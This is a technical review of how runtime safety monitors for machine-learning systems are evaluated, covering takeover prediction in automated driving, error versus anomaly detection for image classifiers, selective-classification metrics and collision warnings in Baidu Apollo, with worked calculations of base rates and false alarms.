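The trajectories gave better predictions than the vehicle state more than three seconds before a disengagement, and slightly worse ones in the last three seconds. The planned paths also became more curved before a disengagement. Kuhn's measure of curvature averaged over 45 degrees in the last four seconds, compared with about 25 degrees in undisturbed driving. A simple classifier that used only the curvature and length of a single planned path had an AUC-ROC of 0.719.

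The 89.1% is an average over all predictions made in the last seven seconds of a sequence, including those made too late to help. It is not the share of disengagements predicted. In the introduction to the thesis, Kuhn gives 89% as the figure for the seven-second warning, but the correct figure is 86%, as the abstract states.

### How the safe driving was chosen

For every disengagement, Kuhn picked one ten-second sequence at random from drives without a disruption, so failures made up exactly half of the data. Kuhn used 80% of the sequences for training, 10% for adjusting the classifiers and 10% for testing. The test set from the original dataset contained 255 failure sequences and 255 safe ones. With 255 failures, a measured recall of 86% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, even if all the sequences are independent.

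The training and test sets may not be independent. Kuhn doesn't mention separating them by drive, date or place, so disengagements at the same roadworks could appear in both. In one of the thesis's examples, a crane was among the parts of the image that most influenced a correct failure prediction. Kuhn takes it as a sign of a construction site, which is a sensible thing for a monitor to react to, but it could also be a landmark that the classifier had seen in training.

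Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, a collection of everyday drives with driver assistance, compared tests on new drivers with tests on later trips by drivers already in the training data. Training on the same drivers' earlier trips raised the AUC-PR by about 0.2 for predicting when people would switch the assistance on, but by only 0.05 for detecting takeovers.

Random sampling also makes the safe cases easy to classify, because most driving is uneventful. The BMW cars were noticeably faster in the safe sequences than in the failures. The vehicle-state classifier evidently learned to treat low speed as a warning sign, because its typical errors were slow drives that went well and fast ones that ended in a disengagement. A monitor that only distinguished an open road from a busy junction would achieve some of the performance Kuhn reported.

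The combined monitor was almost as accurate seven seconds before a takeover as it was just before one. Kuhn presents this as a strength, and early warning does give a driver time to react. But the same result would also be expected if the monitor mainly detected difficult surroundings, much as SelfOracle could score well by detecting heavy rain. Testing it on safe sequences from the same junctions, at similar speeds, would show how well it distinguishes coming failures from ordinary difficult moments.

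### Fifty-four false alarms an hour

Kuhn did not run the monitor over whole drives, so this calculation is only an illustration. An hour contains 360 ten-second sequences. If the monitor makes one decision per sequence and its false positive rate is 15%, it would raise 360 × 0.15 = 54 false alarms an hour.

Suppose the car has one disengagement in ten hours. Those ten hours contain 3,600 sequences, one of which precedes a disengagement. On average the monitor gets 0.86 true alarms and about 540 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 600 is right. For half of the alarms to be right, there would have to be as many false alarms as true ones:

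required false positive rate = 0.86 / 3,599 = 0.024%

That is about 600 times lower than 15%. The result depends on how often the car disengages:

| Disengagements | Share of alarms that are right | False positive rate needed for half to be right |
|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 1 in 64 | 0.24% |
| One in 10 hours | 1 in 630 | 0.024% |
| One in 100 hours | 1 in 6,300 | 0.0024% |

As with Chauffeur, the best driver in the SelfOracle study, a better car makes the same monitor's alarms less reliable.

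Kuhn could lower the false positive rate by raising the alarm threshold, and an AUC-ROC of 0.956 leaves some room for that. But the test set is too small to show how far the rate could fall. It has about 260 safe sequences, so a single false alarm means a rate of 0.4%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.024%, a tester would need about 12,500 independent safe sequences without a false alarm, or 35 hours of driving. All the safe sequences in the dataset, including those used for training, total about seven hours.

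Treating each sequence as one decision probably understates the monitor's false alarm rate. The monitor makes ten predictions a second, so its score can cross the threshold at any point in a ten-second sequence, and more than 15% of safe sequences may contain an alarm. But many of the false alarms would cluster at difficult junctions.

A seven-second warning is also short for some people. Kuhn cites a simulator study in which drivers who had not been watching the road needed up to 40 seconds to regain full control. The monitor would suit an attentive safety driver, or a car that slows down in response to the warning, better than a passenger who is reading.

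### What a disengagement says about danger

Treating disengagements as failures is practical because test drives need safety drivers anyway. Every intervention provides a label from someone who was watching the road, with no extra labelling work. Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement would have led to a crash, but argues that, without actual crashes, disengagements are the closest available substitute.

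Disengagements include very different events. *DRARL* (2025), which uses disengagements to retrain driving software, excludes casual interventions by the driver because they reveal no fault in the software. It also points out that the cause of a real failure may lie well before the disengagement. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study with Tesla users, reports that automatic disengagements can result from the driver's behaviour, for instance when steering-wheel sensors suggest that the driver is not paying attention.

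*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) gives an idea of how many takeovers are routine. It covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 people using driver assistance in daily traffic. Removing turns, lane changes, stops at traffic lights and unclear cases left 6,206, or 38%. The share of routine takeovers should be smaller in BMW's tests, since the prototypes attempted turns and lane changes themselves, but a careful safety driver will still intervene in many situations that the car would have got through safely.

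This mixture can hide a serious weakness. If 80 of 100 disengagements are merely cautious and 20 prevent a collision, a monitor that predicts all the cautious ones and none of the others has a recall of 80%. Kuhn reports automatic and human disengagements together and suggests separating them in future work. This matters because the car already detects the automatic ones. Predicting them gives a few seconds' extra notice, possibly by learning when the car's own safety rules will switch the automation off, while predicting the human ones could reveal dangers that the car would otherwise have driven into.

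Some dangerous moments also pass without a disengagement, because the safety driver notices too late or another road user gets out of the way. Kuhn's method would label such a moment as successful driving and count an alarm during it as false.

Once the safety driver brakes, nobody can observe what the automation would have done next, so the recording cannot show whether the intervention was necessary. Testers can continue the scene in a simulator with the automation still in control, but then they have to assume how other road users would have reacted. They can also ask the driver after each intervention how dangerous the situation was, which takes little effort but gives only an opinion.

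Wang and Zhou fitted a model of how drivers brake behind another vehicle, using recordings of human driving after takeovers, and applied it to the assisted driving before takeovers. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead faster than the modelled human driver would have. This suggests that some interventions were well founded, but it doesn't show whether a crash would have followed without them.

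Even the time of a disengagement is uncertain. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering that Wang and Zhou analysed, the driver had begun to act before the assistance switched off, so a monitor that uses the car's movements may be reacting to the driver. This could inflate Kuhn's results for predictions made in the last second or so before a disengagement, but hardly those made seven seconds before.

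The danger can continue after the driver takes over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to a collision at current speeds was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. Evaluators judging how serious a takeover was should therefore include the seconds after it.

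### Departures from human driving

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used drives in which a human did all the driving, so they had no takeovers to interpret. They trained a network to predict the driver's speed and steering-wheel angle from camera images and recent driving data. They counted a failure when either prediction differed from the human's value by more than a set limit at any time in the next two seconds. They tested three pairs of limits, from 5 degrees and 2 km/h to 10 degrees and 5 km/h.

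Hecker and colleagues divided about 150,000 short sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on the first part and the failure predictor on the second, and tested both on the third. A network makes unusually small errors on its own training data, so a failure predictor trained on the first part would have learned from too few mistakes.

They compared how many failures would remain if a human took over in the riskiest scenes with how many would remain if a human took over at regular intervals for the same share of the time. With the loosest limit and 25% human driving, they report a "safety gain" of 153.7%. This figure makes sense if it compares the remaining failures. Regular intervals would leave 75% of failures and the predictor would leave 75 / 2.537, or about 30%, so handing over the riskiest quarter of the driving would avoid about 70% of failures.

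With the strictest limit, the gain was only 19%, so 63% of failures remained. Hecker and colleagues suspect that small irregularities in the human driving had too much influence. The base rate may also have limited the gain. If half of all scenes counted as failures, even a perfect predictor could remove at most half of the failures by handing over a quarter of the scenes.

This way of reporting results handles long alarms well because it counts every second of human driving. The label is weaker because it treats the human's driving as correct even when it is poor. A network that does not know the destination may also predict driving straight on where the human turns left, and both choices can be safe. Hecker and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly why many failures occurred at junctions. The network also never controlled the car, so its small errors could not build up until the car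 left its lane.

### Disagreement with Tesla's Autopilot

In *Arguing Machines* (2017), Fridman, Ding and colleagues tried to predict real disengagements without training on any. Their data covered 420 hours of driving by 16 Teslas with first-generation Autopilot and included 6,500 disengagements by drivers or by the system. They trained a network to steer from camera images and compared its steering angle with Autopilot's. The monitor predicted a disengagement when the two angles differed by an average of more than about 3.3 degrees over one second.

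According to the abstract, the method predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators had labelled as challenging. In the body of the paper, however, 90.4% is the method's accuracy, and all disengagements count as challenging. That accuracy is 100% minus an average error rate of 9.6% on windows drawn evenly from disengagement periods and other driving.

Fridman and colleagues give enough information to estimate precision on the road. They defined a disengagement period as the five seconds before a disengagement and the one second after it. The 6,500 periods make up about 2.6% of the 420 hours. If both error rates were 9.6%, about 20% of the one-second windows with an alarm would fall in a disengagement period. This precision is far higher than in the BMW illustration because disengagements were more frequent, at over 15 an hour.

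Including the second after the disengagement is a problem for a method meant to predict disengagements. By then the driver is steering, and a sharp correction can cause the disagreement. Many drivers probably began to steer earlier, as drivers did in Wang and Zhou's recordings.

Kuhn reran the method on the BMW data, where it had an AUC-ROC of 0.578, close to guessing. An ensemble of five steering networks reached 0.635, much worse than ensembles did in Grewal and colleagues' simulator study. Part of the gap may be due to the training data, which covered less than six hours of BMW driving. City driving is also harder for any method that compares steering angles, because two systems can disagree at a junction by choosing different routes. Kuhn's own classifiers had the advantage of learning from about 2,000 disengagements by the same type of car.

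### Takeover prediction in 2026

*BATON* reports a stricter test, on 162 hours of driving by 150 people. Nearly all the takeovers were from openpilot, an add-on system that steers the car, used with the car's own cruise control. Wang and colleagues trained and tested on different drivers, and predicted whether a takeover would come within three seconds. They treated detecting a takeover that the driver may already have begun as a separate task from anticipating one. For anticipation, they left out data on the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, and ended every positive window at least a second before the driver acted.

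| | Base rate | Best AUC-PR | Recall at one false alarm an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a takeover | 12% | 0.514 | 28% |
| Anticipating a takeover | 3.5% | 0.070 | at most 2% |

Most of the apparent ability to predict takeovers came from observing the driver's actions. Adding video, the driver's posture or up to a minute of earlier driving did not raise the anticipation score above 0.07. The anticipation test contained only 92 takeovers, but results were similar for a second group of drivers with 160. Wang and colleagues conclude that the recorded signals contain little advance information about takeovers, and suggest measuring the driver's gaze or physical state.

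Kuhn's results look much better than those in *BATON*, and the balanced test set explains only part of the difference. A recall of 86% and a false positive rate of 15% would give a precision of 17% at a base rate of 3.5%. The best anticipation model in *BATON* had a precision of 7%, averaged over all levels of recall.

The two studies also predicted different events. Drivers initiated 92.5% of the takeovers in *BATON*, perhaps often for reasons the car's sensors couldn't detect, such as wanting to drive the next stretch themselves. BMW's disengagements included automatic ones, and Kuhn had access to the car's planned trajectories. The easy safe sequences and the possible overlap between training and test drives may explain the rest of the gap in results. Testing Kuhn's monitor on complete drives from a later month, with human and automatic disengagements scored separately, would show how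 much of its advantage remains.

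## Image classifiers: detecting unusual inputs versus detecting errors

Testers can identify failures more clearly from an image classifier's errors than from takeovers. The classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as types of traffic sign, and testers can compare its answer with the true class. A monitor for a classifier should raise an alarm when the answer is wrong. Many researchers instead score monitors on whether they flag unusual images, known as out-of-distribution inputs, which can give very different results.

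Suppose a classifier processes 10,000 images, of which 200 are unusual. It misclassifies 30% of the unusual images and 3% of the ordinary ones. A perfect anomaly detector flags all 200 unusual images and no others.

| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual image (alarm) | 60 | 140 |
| Ordinary image (no alarm) | 294 | 9,506 |

The detector has a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% when scored against anomaly labels. Scored against error labels, the same alarms have a recall of 60 / 354, or 17%, and a precision of 30%. The classifier makes most of its mistakes on ordinary images because there are so many more of them than unusual ones.

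### Three monitors on 79 datasets

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, scored monitors both ways. They chose three published methods that take their information from different places:

- ALOOC rebuilds the input image and measures the error, much as SelfOracle does.
- Outside-the-Box records the range of the network's internal activations for each class during training and flags any image that falls outside it.
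- ODIN uses the classifier's confidence in its answer, rescaled to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

The 79 test sets came from images of German and Belgian traffic signs and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and cars. Each set mixed ordinary images with one of five kinds of anomaly: unknown classes, noise, severe sensor failures that produce, for example, a black image, shifts such as snow or a change in brightness, and adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake.

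The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four outcome counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect monitor has an MCC of 1, guessing scores 0, and a monitor that is always wrong scores −1. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the three monitors were no more accurate than a random one. That is fair overall, but the results varied a lot. On unknown classes, the MCC ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. ALOOC scored 0.81 on German signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog.

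Poor thresholds may explain some of the failures. When the researchers mixed Belgian signs with German ones, ODIN put at least 99% of both groups on the same side of its threshold. The researchers had set the threshold to the lowest confidence ODIN gave any training image, because ODIN's inventors had not specified one. An AUC-ROC would have shown whether the underlying score was better than this result suggests.

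The paper's separate false positive and false negative rates are hard to interpret. A monitor's false positive rate on ordinary images should not depend on which anomalies are in the test. But ALOOC's false positive rate on German signs is 0% in the snow test and 93% in the fog test, while its false negative rate is 29% in both. Perhaps ordinary images are the positive class in these results, which would not change the MCC.

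The researchers also discarded every answer that set off an alarm and measured how this changed the classifier's performance on ordinary images. On German signs, the classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96, and adding a monitor lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.64. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. This scoring counts a discarded correct answer as a mistake, which is harsh if the car can take another picture.

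### A perfect anomaly detector still misses errors

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should score monitors on how well they detect the classifier's errors. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection. An image x is outside the scope of a classifier f if f(x) differs from the true class.

One of their arguments is that nobody can say exactly where anomalies begin. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These figures don't determine at which step a bright photograph becomes an anomaly. Error labels avoid that decision, but they apply to only one classifier. If engineers replace it with a better one, some of the monitor's true alarms become false alarms even though the images are the same.

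Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect anomaly detector by using the anomaly labels directly. They tested it in 54 scenarios, which combined three image collections, nine sets of anomalies for each, and two classifiers. When the anomalies were images from unknown classes, every alarm was correct, because a classifier cannot correctly label an image whose class is not among its options. But the median recall for errors was below 93%, because the classifiers also made mistakes on ordinary images. Recall was lower still for altered and adversarial images, and precision also dropped because the classifiers labelled many of those images correctly.

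These recall figures depend on how many anomalies the test contains. Suppose a test set combines 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images with copies brightened until the classifier's accuracy on them falls to 55.2%. A perfect anomaly detector would catch 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%. If only 1% of the images were brightened, its recall would be about 7%. Test sets with as many anomalies as ordinary images therefore make anomaly detection look much more useful than it would be in everyday operation.

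The choice of label also changed how real monitors compared. Among six published methods, Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for anomalies. The other five each used the threshold that maximised their F1 score on the test data, so the comparison is better evidence of the labels' effect than of which monitor is best.

Error labels may also help train a monitor. Engineers normally fit a monitor to all the classifier's training images, including the few it gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues removed the misclassified images, the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose from 75% to 77%, and its precision stayed at 68%.

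### Reasons to test on anomalies as well

The best argument for a separate anomaly test is precaution, since a correct answer on a very strange image may be luck, and a test set contains only the strange images that somebody thought to collect. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore propose three kinds of monitor. The first checks whether the system is operating in the conditions its designers specified, the second whether the input resembles the training data, and the third whether the network or its output shows signs of an error. They would score the third kind only on errors, but let the second reject unusual images that the network might have got right.

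The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) supports using error labels but still recommends testing against every type of threat that a safety analysis identifies. Evaluators can do both by using error labels and reporting the results for each type of threat separately, as with injected faults.

Unknown classes are a special case because any answer the classifier gives is wrong. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) suggest testing for them without the ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. If those images were included and labelled as normal, a monitor would lose points for flagging real mistakes. Labelling them as errors would obscure how well the monitor recognises unknown classes.

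Rejecting unusual inputs as a precaution is reasonable when they are rare and the system can manage without an answer. Evaluators still need to count the correct answers that the monitor discards, because a monitor can prevent every error by rejecting every input.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Error labels treat all mistakes as equally bad. A car that reads a 30 km/h speed limit as 20 will annoy the drivers behind it, while a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit may kill someone. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that take this into account. For each test image, the evaluator estimates a safety score S and a mission score M for what the system does next. The measures are averages over n images:

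- Safety Gain = (1/n) × Σ (S with the monitor − S without it)
- Residual Hazard = (1/n) × Σ (S with a perfect classifier − S with the monitor)
- Availability Cost = (1/n) × Σ (M without the monitor − M with it)

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the total hazard of the system without a monitor. In the simplest case, every missed error and every false alarm loses one point. If p is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong, r the monitor's recall and f its false positive rate, then

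- Safety Gain = TP / n = p × r
- Residual Hazard = FN / n = p × (1 − r)
- Availability Cost = FP / n = (1 − p) × f

In this case the three measures are just recall and the false positive rate multiplied by how often each situation occurs. They are more informative when errors differ in harm. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 road signs and makes 80 mild errors, each with a harm of 0.1, and 20 severe ones, each with a harm of 1.

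| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild errors caught, out of 80 | 76 | 32 |
| Severe errors caught, out of 20 | 4 | 18 |
| False alarms, out of 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Safety Gain | 0.0116 | 0.0212 |
| Residual Hazard | 0.0164 | 0.0068 |
| Availability Cost | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Monitor A has higher recall, but it removes 41% of the hazard, while B removes 76%. This result depends on the harm values chosen. A would be better if a mild error were more than about a third as harmful as a severe one.

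None of the three measures shows directly whether a monitor is better than guessing. In one of Guerin and colleagues' own experiments, a CIFAR-10 monitor that used the classifier's internal features had a Safety Gain of 0.074, a Residual Hazard of 0.251 and an Availability Cost of 0.154. These figures imply that the recall (0.074 / 0.325) and the false positive rate (0.154 / 0.675) were both 23%, so discarding 23% of the images at random would have worked as well.

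Evaluators can also put misses and false alarms on a single scale. If a miss costs C_miss, a false alarm costs C_false and a true alarm costs nothing, the expected cost per case is

p × (1 − r) × C_miss + (1 − p) × f × C_false

*Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers* (Petty, 2025) describes cost curves, which Drummond and Holte introduced in 2006. These curves plot a scaled version of this cost across all operating conditions. They include a monitor that never raises an alarm and one that always does, so they show when a real monitor is worth having.

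At a base rate of 1%, a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate is better than no monitor if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false positive. If a miss is more than about 940 times as bad, raising an alarm on every input is better still. At a base rate of 0.1%, these thresholds rise to about 56 and 9,500. Which error is worse depends on the application. An illustrative weighting in Petty's slides makes a false positive ten times as bad as a miss, whereas F3 treats a miss as worse.

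### Finding the runway

Dario and colleagues used the three safety measures to test monitors for an aircraft that finds the runway with a camera. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. The detector made errors on 20.2% of the test images.

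The team built one monitor of each kind. The position monitor checked that the aircraft was within a normal approach path. The image monitor compared four simple properties, including brightness and saturation, with their usual ranges in the training images. The network monitor checked the detector's internal values, much as Outside-the-Box does. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the other three.

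| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Network | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The three monitors have similar Safety Gains, but only the network monitor was clearly better than random rejection at finding errors. About 38% of the images it rejected contained an error, compared with 20% of all images. The position and image monitors were hardly better than random rejection.

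Dario and colleagues call the monitors complementary because their combined Safety Gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. The monitors did catch mostly different errors, but three monitors with the same recall figures that raised alarms independently of one another would have done so too. Together, those independent monitors would have caught 51% of errors, slightly more than the 48% caught in the experiment.

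A second experiment better supports the precautionary argument. The researchers added noise, blur, fog or extra brightness to the test images at three levels. With the lightest noise, the runway detector made errors on 31.9% of images. The network monitor caught only 12% of these errors and rejected 17% of the correct results, which is worse than guessing. The image monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of all images.

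That may be the right response to a noisy camera, if the pilots can land without the system. Dario and colleagues argue that high rejection rates are acceptable because such conditions are rare. The image monitor reacted less strongly to the middle level of an effect like looking through frosted glass, where it caught 16% of errors and rejected 22% of correct results. The researchers acknowledge that all the monitors reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system.

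### Risk and coverage for classifiers that may abstain

Rejecting an image matters less if someone else can deal with it. For example, a classifier that reads medical scans could pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Researchers call this selective classification. Coverage is the share of images that the classifier answers, and is unrelated to the fault coverage of computer systems. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

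- Coverage = (TN + FN) / n
- Selective risk = FN / (TN + FN)

Together, the three landing monitors reject 41% of images, for a coverage of 59%, and lower the selective risk (the error rate among the remaining images) from 20.2% to 17.7%. The network monitor alone lowers it to 18.1% with a coverage of 89%. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off at every threshold.

Jaeger and colleagues recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the main measure for all methods of detecting a classifier's failures. They found four research fields working on that problem under different names, each with its own tests and often without comparing its methods with the others'. One common test, the AUC-ROC for separating wrong answers from right ones, can mislead when a method also changes the classifier, because each method then has a different set of errors to detect. A method that makes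 the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect and so score higher.

Earlier work had reported that ConfidNet separates right from wrong answers better than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this, but found that dropout made the classifier more accurate. AURC reflects both the separation and the classifier's accuracy, and a lower value is better. On CIFAR-100, dropout had an AURC of 0.067 and ConfidNet 0.073. Dropout also had the lower AURC on CIFAR-10, but by a much smaller margin.

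The study compared 13 confidence scores under many conditions, including noise, new subtypes of known classes and unknown classes. Overall, none of the more elaborate methods beat the simplest one, which uses the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted class. Methods designed to detect anomalies did best only when the unknown classes were very different from the training images.

Earlier studies may also have tested this simple baseline unfairly. A very confident classifier gives many images probabilities so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 1, and those images can no longer be ranked. For one classifier on CIFAR-10, calculating with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers lowered the AUC-ROC from 0.949 to 0.859. A new method could have appeared to beat the baseline only because of rounding.

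In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) found that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. At a very strict threshold the classifier answers only a few images, so one wrong answer among them makes the selective risk very high.

Suppose a classifier orders ten images from most to least confident and gets two of them wrong. The errors are in first and last place in one ordering, and in fifth and sixth place in another. Both orderings have an AUC-ROC of 0.5, but selective risk, averaged over the ten possible levels of coverage, is 0.30 for the first ordering and 0.15 for the second.

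Traub and colleagues instead divide the undetected errors by the number of all images, including the rejected ones:

generalized risk = FN / n

This is the same as Residual Hazard when all errors are equally harmful. In the ten-image example, its average is 0.11 for both orderings. They call the area under the new curve AUGRC. If a is the classifier's accuracy and A is the AUC-ROC for its errors, then for a large test set

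AUGRC = (1 − A) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

A more accurate classifier or a better ordering always improves this value, which is not true of AURC. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 methods on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, one method had scored better than another on AURC despite being worse in both accuracy and ordering. This happened because the other method made a handful of its 446 errors with high confidence, and many of those confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

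AUGRC is a better summary for comparing methods, but it still averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A hospital that uses a classifier's output only for the quarter of scans with the highest confidence scores should care most about confident errors, so it needs the selective risk at 25% coverage, measured on scans with carefully checked labels.

### From single images to a car that stops

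A car takes many pictures before it reaches a pedestrian, so its chance of stopping can be very different from the classifier's recall on one picture. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates that chance for a simple simulated car.

The car moves along a row of 65 cells towards a stretch of pavement that holds a pedestrian, another object or nothing. It must stop just before a pedestrian and must not stop otherwise. At every step the classifier labels what is on the pavement, and the car acts on that label alone. It prepares to stop for a pedestrian, slows to a crawl for an object, and speeds up if the pavement seems empty. Its speed can change by at most one cell per step.

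Badithela and colleagues combine the classifier's error rates with these rules in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. In their main example, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15, and as empty pavement with probability 3/15. A car that starts at ten cells per step must slow down at every step to stop in time. For the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "object" makes it slow down. At the last step only "pedestrian" will do:

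P(stop) = (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895

A recall of 67% for a single picture therefore gives a 9% chance of stopping. (The paper prints 0.895 by mistake.) If missed pedestrians are split evenly between the other two labels, the same calculation shows that a recall of 95% gives a 76% chance of stopping, and a recall of 99% gives a 95% chance. A slower car is more likely to stop because it has more opportunities to recover from a wrong label.

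Higher recall with lower precision made the simulated car stop more reliably for pedestrians, but also more often when no pedestrian was there. Neither measure alone could satisfy both requirements. The study calculates precision as if the three situations were equally common, so its precision figures would be much too high for a road where most of the pavement is empty.

The calculation assumes that each label is independent of the previous one. In practice, a classifier that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat will probably miss the same person in the next picture. This correlation can help or hurt, depending on the controller. The simulated car needs an unbroken run of good labels, which is more likely when the labels tend to agree. A car that brakes after any single detection would do worse, because ten pictures would give it little more chance of detecting the pedestrian than one.

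False alarms accumulate over time in the same way. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency brake that reacted to detected pedestrians and to alarms from a monitor. They ran 53 drives of 220 frames each, with faults such as smoke, sun glare or missing pixels in the images. The monitor looked good when measured on individual frames, with a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 9%. But it prevented only half of the accidents, which occurred in 15% of the drives without it, and it reduced the time the car spent driving by 80%.

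Availability fell so far because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the drive. Even a false positive rate of 1% per frame would stop 89% of drives of this length if the alarms were independent. A real car could start driving again after a false alarm, so the 80% figure is probably too pessimistic. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which makes the accident figures too optimistic.

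In another of their examples, false alarms were dangerous. A drone that has lost its position looks for a safe place to land, and a monitor can reject the places it proposes. If the monitor rejects all of them, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on individual landing places, but about a third when scored on where the drone finally came down, because some of the places the monitor had rejected were safer than the ground below the parachute.

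## Counting frames or counting crashes: collision warnings in Baidu Apollo

A collision can take several seconds to develop, so evaluators can score a monitor on every frame, every crash or every trip. In July 2026, Cheng, Briand and Xie published *EvoEye*, a test of a collision monitor for Baidu's Apollo driving system. On simulated highway trips, the monitor raised an alarm in 49% of the frames recorded within three seconds of a crash, and on every trip that ended in a crash. It also raised an alarm on 42 of the 50 trips that ended safely.

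### Apollo's messages as input

SelfOracle uses only camera images, while EvoEye uses the messages that pass between Apollo's software modules: the obstacles Apollo has detected, the paths it expects them to take, its own planned path, and its steering, throttle and brake commands. A small neural network combines the last five frames of messages into a risk score between 0 and 1. It learns from recordings of both crashes and safe trips, whereas SelfOracle learns only from normal driving.

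The researchers ran Apollo in the CARLA simulator in two situations. In one, six other vehicles on a highway overtake, cut in and brake suddenly. In the other, five vehicles turn or cross in front of the car at an intersection without protected turns. The researchers randomized settings such as the other vehicles' speeds for each trip.

| Test set | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 75 | 132 |
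| Trips with a crash | 25 (33%) | 99 (75%) |
| Frames | 32,546 | 29,783 |
| Unsafe frames | 1,242 (3.8%) | 4,551 (15.3%) |

A frame is unsafe if a collision follows within three seconds. This limit is based on earlier studies that put the useful time for preventing a crash at 0.5 to 3 seconds before impact. Alarms in the last half-second also count as correct, although braking can hardly help by then.

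At the stated 20 frames a second, each crash should have 60 unsafe frames, but the average is 50 on the highway and 46 at the intersection. The averages are almost the same in the training and validation sets, so the real frame rate was probably a little below 20.

The researchers set two alarm thresholds on separate validation trips, aiming for false positive rates of 1% and 5% per frame. They kept these thresholds for the test to avoid tuning on the test failures. The highway thresholds turned out too loose. The test results imply false positive rates of 1.9% and 7.0%, perhaps because the validation set had only 25 highway trips.

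### 49% of frames, 100% of trips

In the trip scores, a trip counts as alarmed if even one frame has an alarm. The table compares both ways of counting the same alarms.

| | Highway, by frame | Highway, by trip | Intersection, by frame | Intersection, by trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% setting: recall | 49% | 100% | 65% | 99% |
| 5% setting: precision | 22% | 37% | 71% | 79% |
| 5% setting: false positive rate | 7.0% | 84% | 4.8% | 79% |
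| 1% setting: recall | 25% | 84% | 25% | 65% |
| 1% setting: precision | 35% | 41% | 86% | 94% |
| 1% setting: false positive rate | 1.9% | 60% | 0.7% | 12% |

The paper does not give the false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures. On the highway at the 5% setting, 25 crash trips had an alarm and precision was 37.3%. So 67 trips had an alarm in total (25 / 0.373), and 42 of those were safe.

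A driver needs only one timely alarm, so a frame recall of 49% does not mean that the monitor missed half of the crashes, and trip recall is closer to what matters in practice. But false alarms also add up over a trip, so a trip recall of 100% means little without the accompanying 84% figure.

The AUC-ROC also falls when the researchers count by trip, from 0.918 to 0.836 at the intersection and from 0.774 to 0.632 on the highway, which is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

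All these results are for the monitor after its first round of training. The researchers then spent six hours searching for simulated trips on which its predictions were most wrong, and retrained it on them. At the 5% setting, frame recall rose from 49% to 56% on the highway and from 65% to 75% at the intersection. Retraining on six hours of randomly chosen trips instead gave 43% and 70%, so the search helped.

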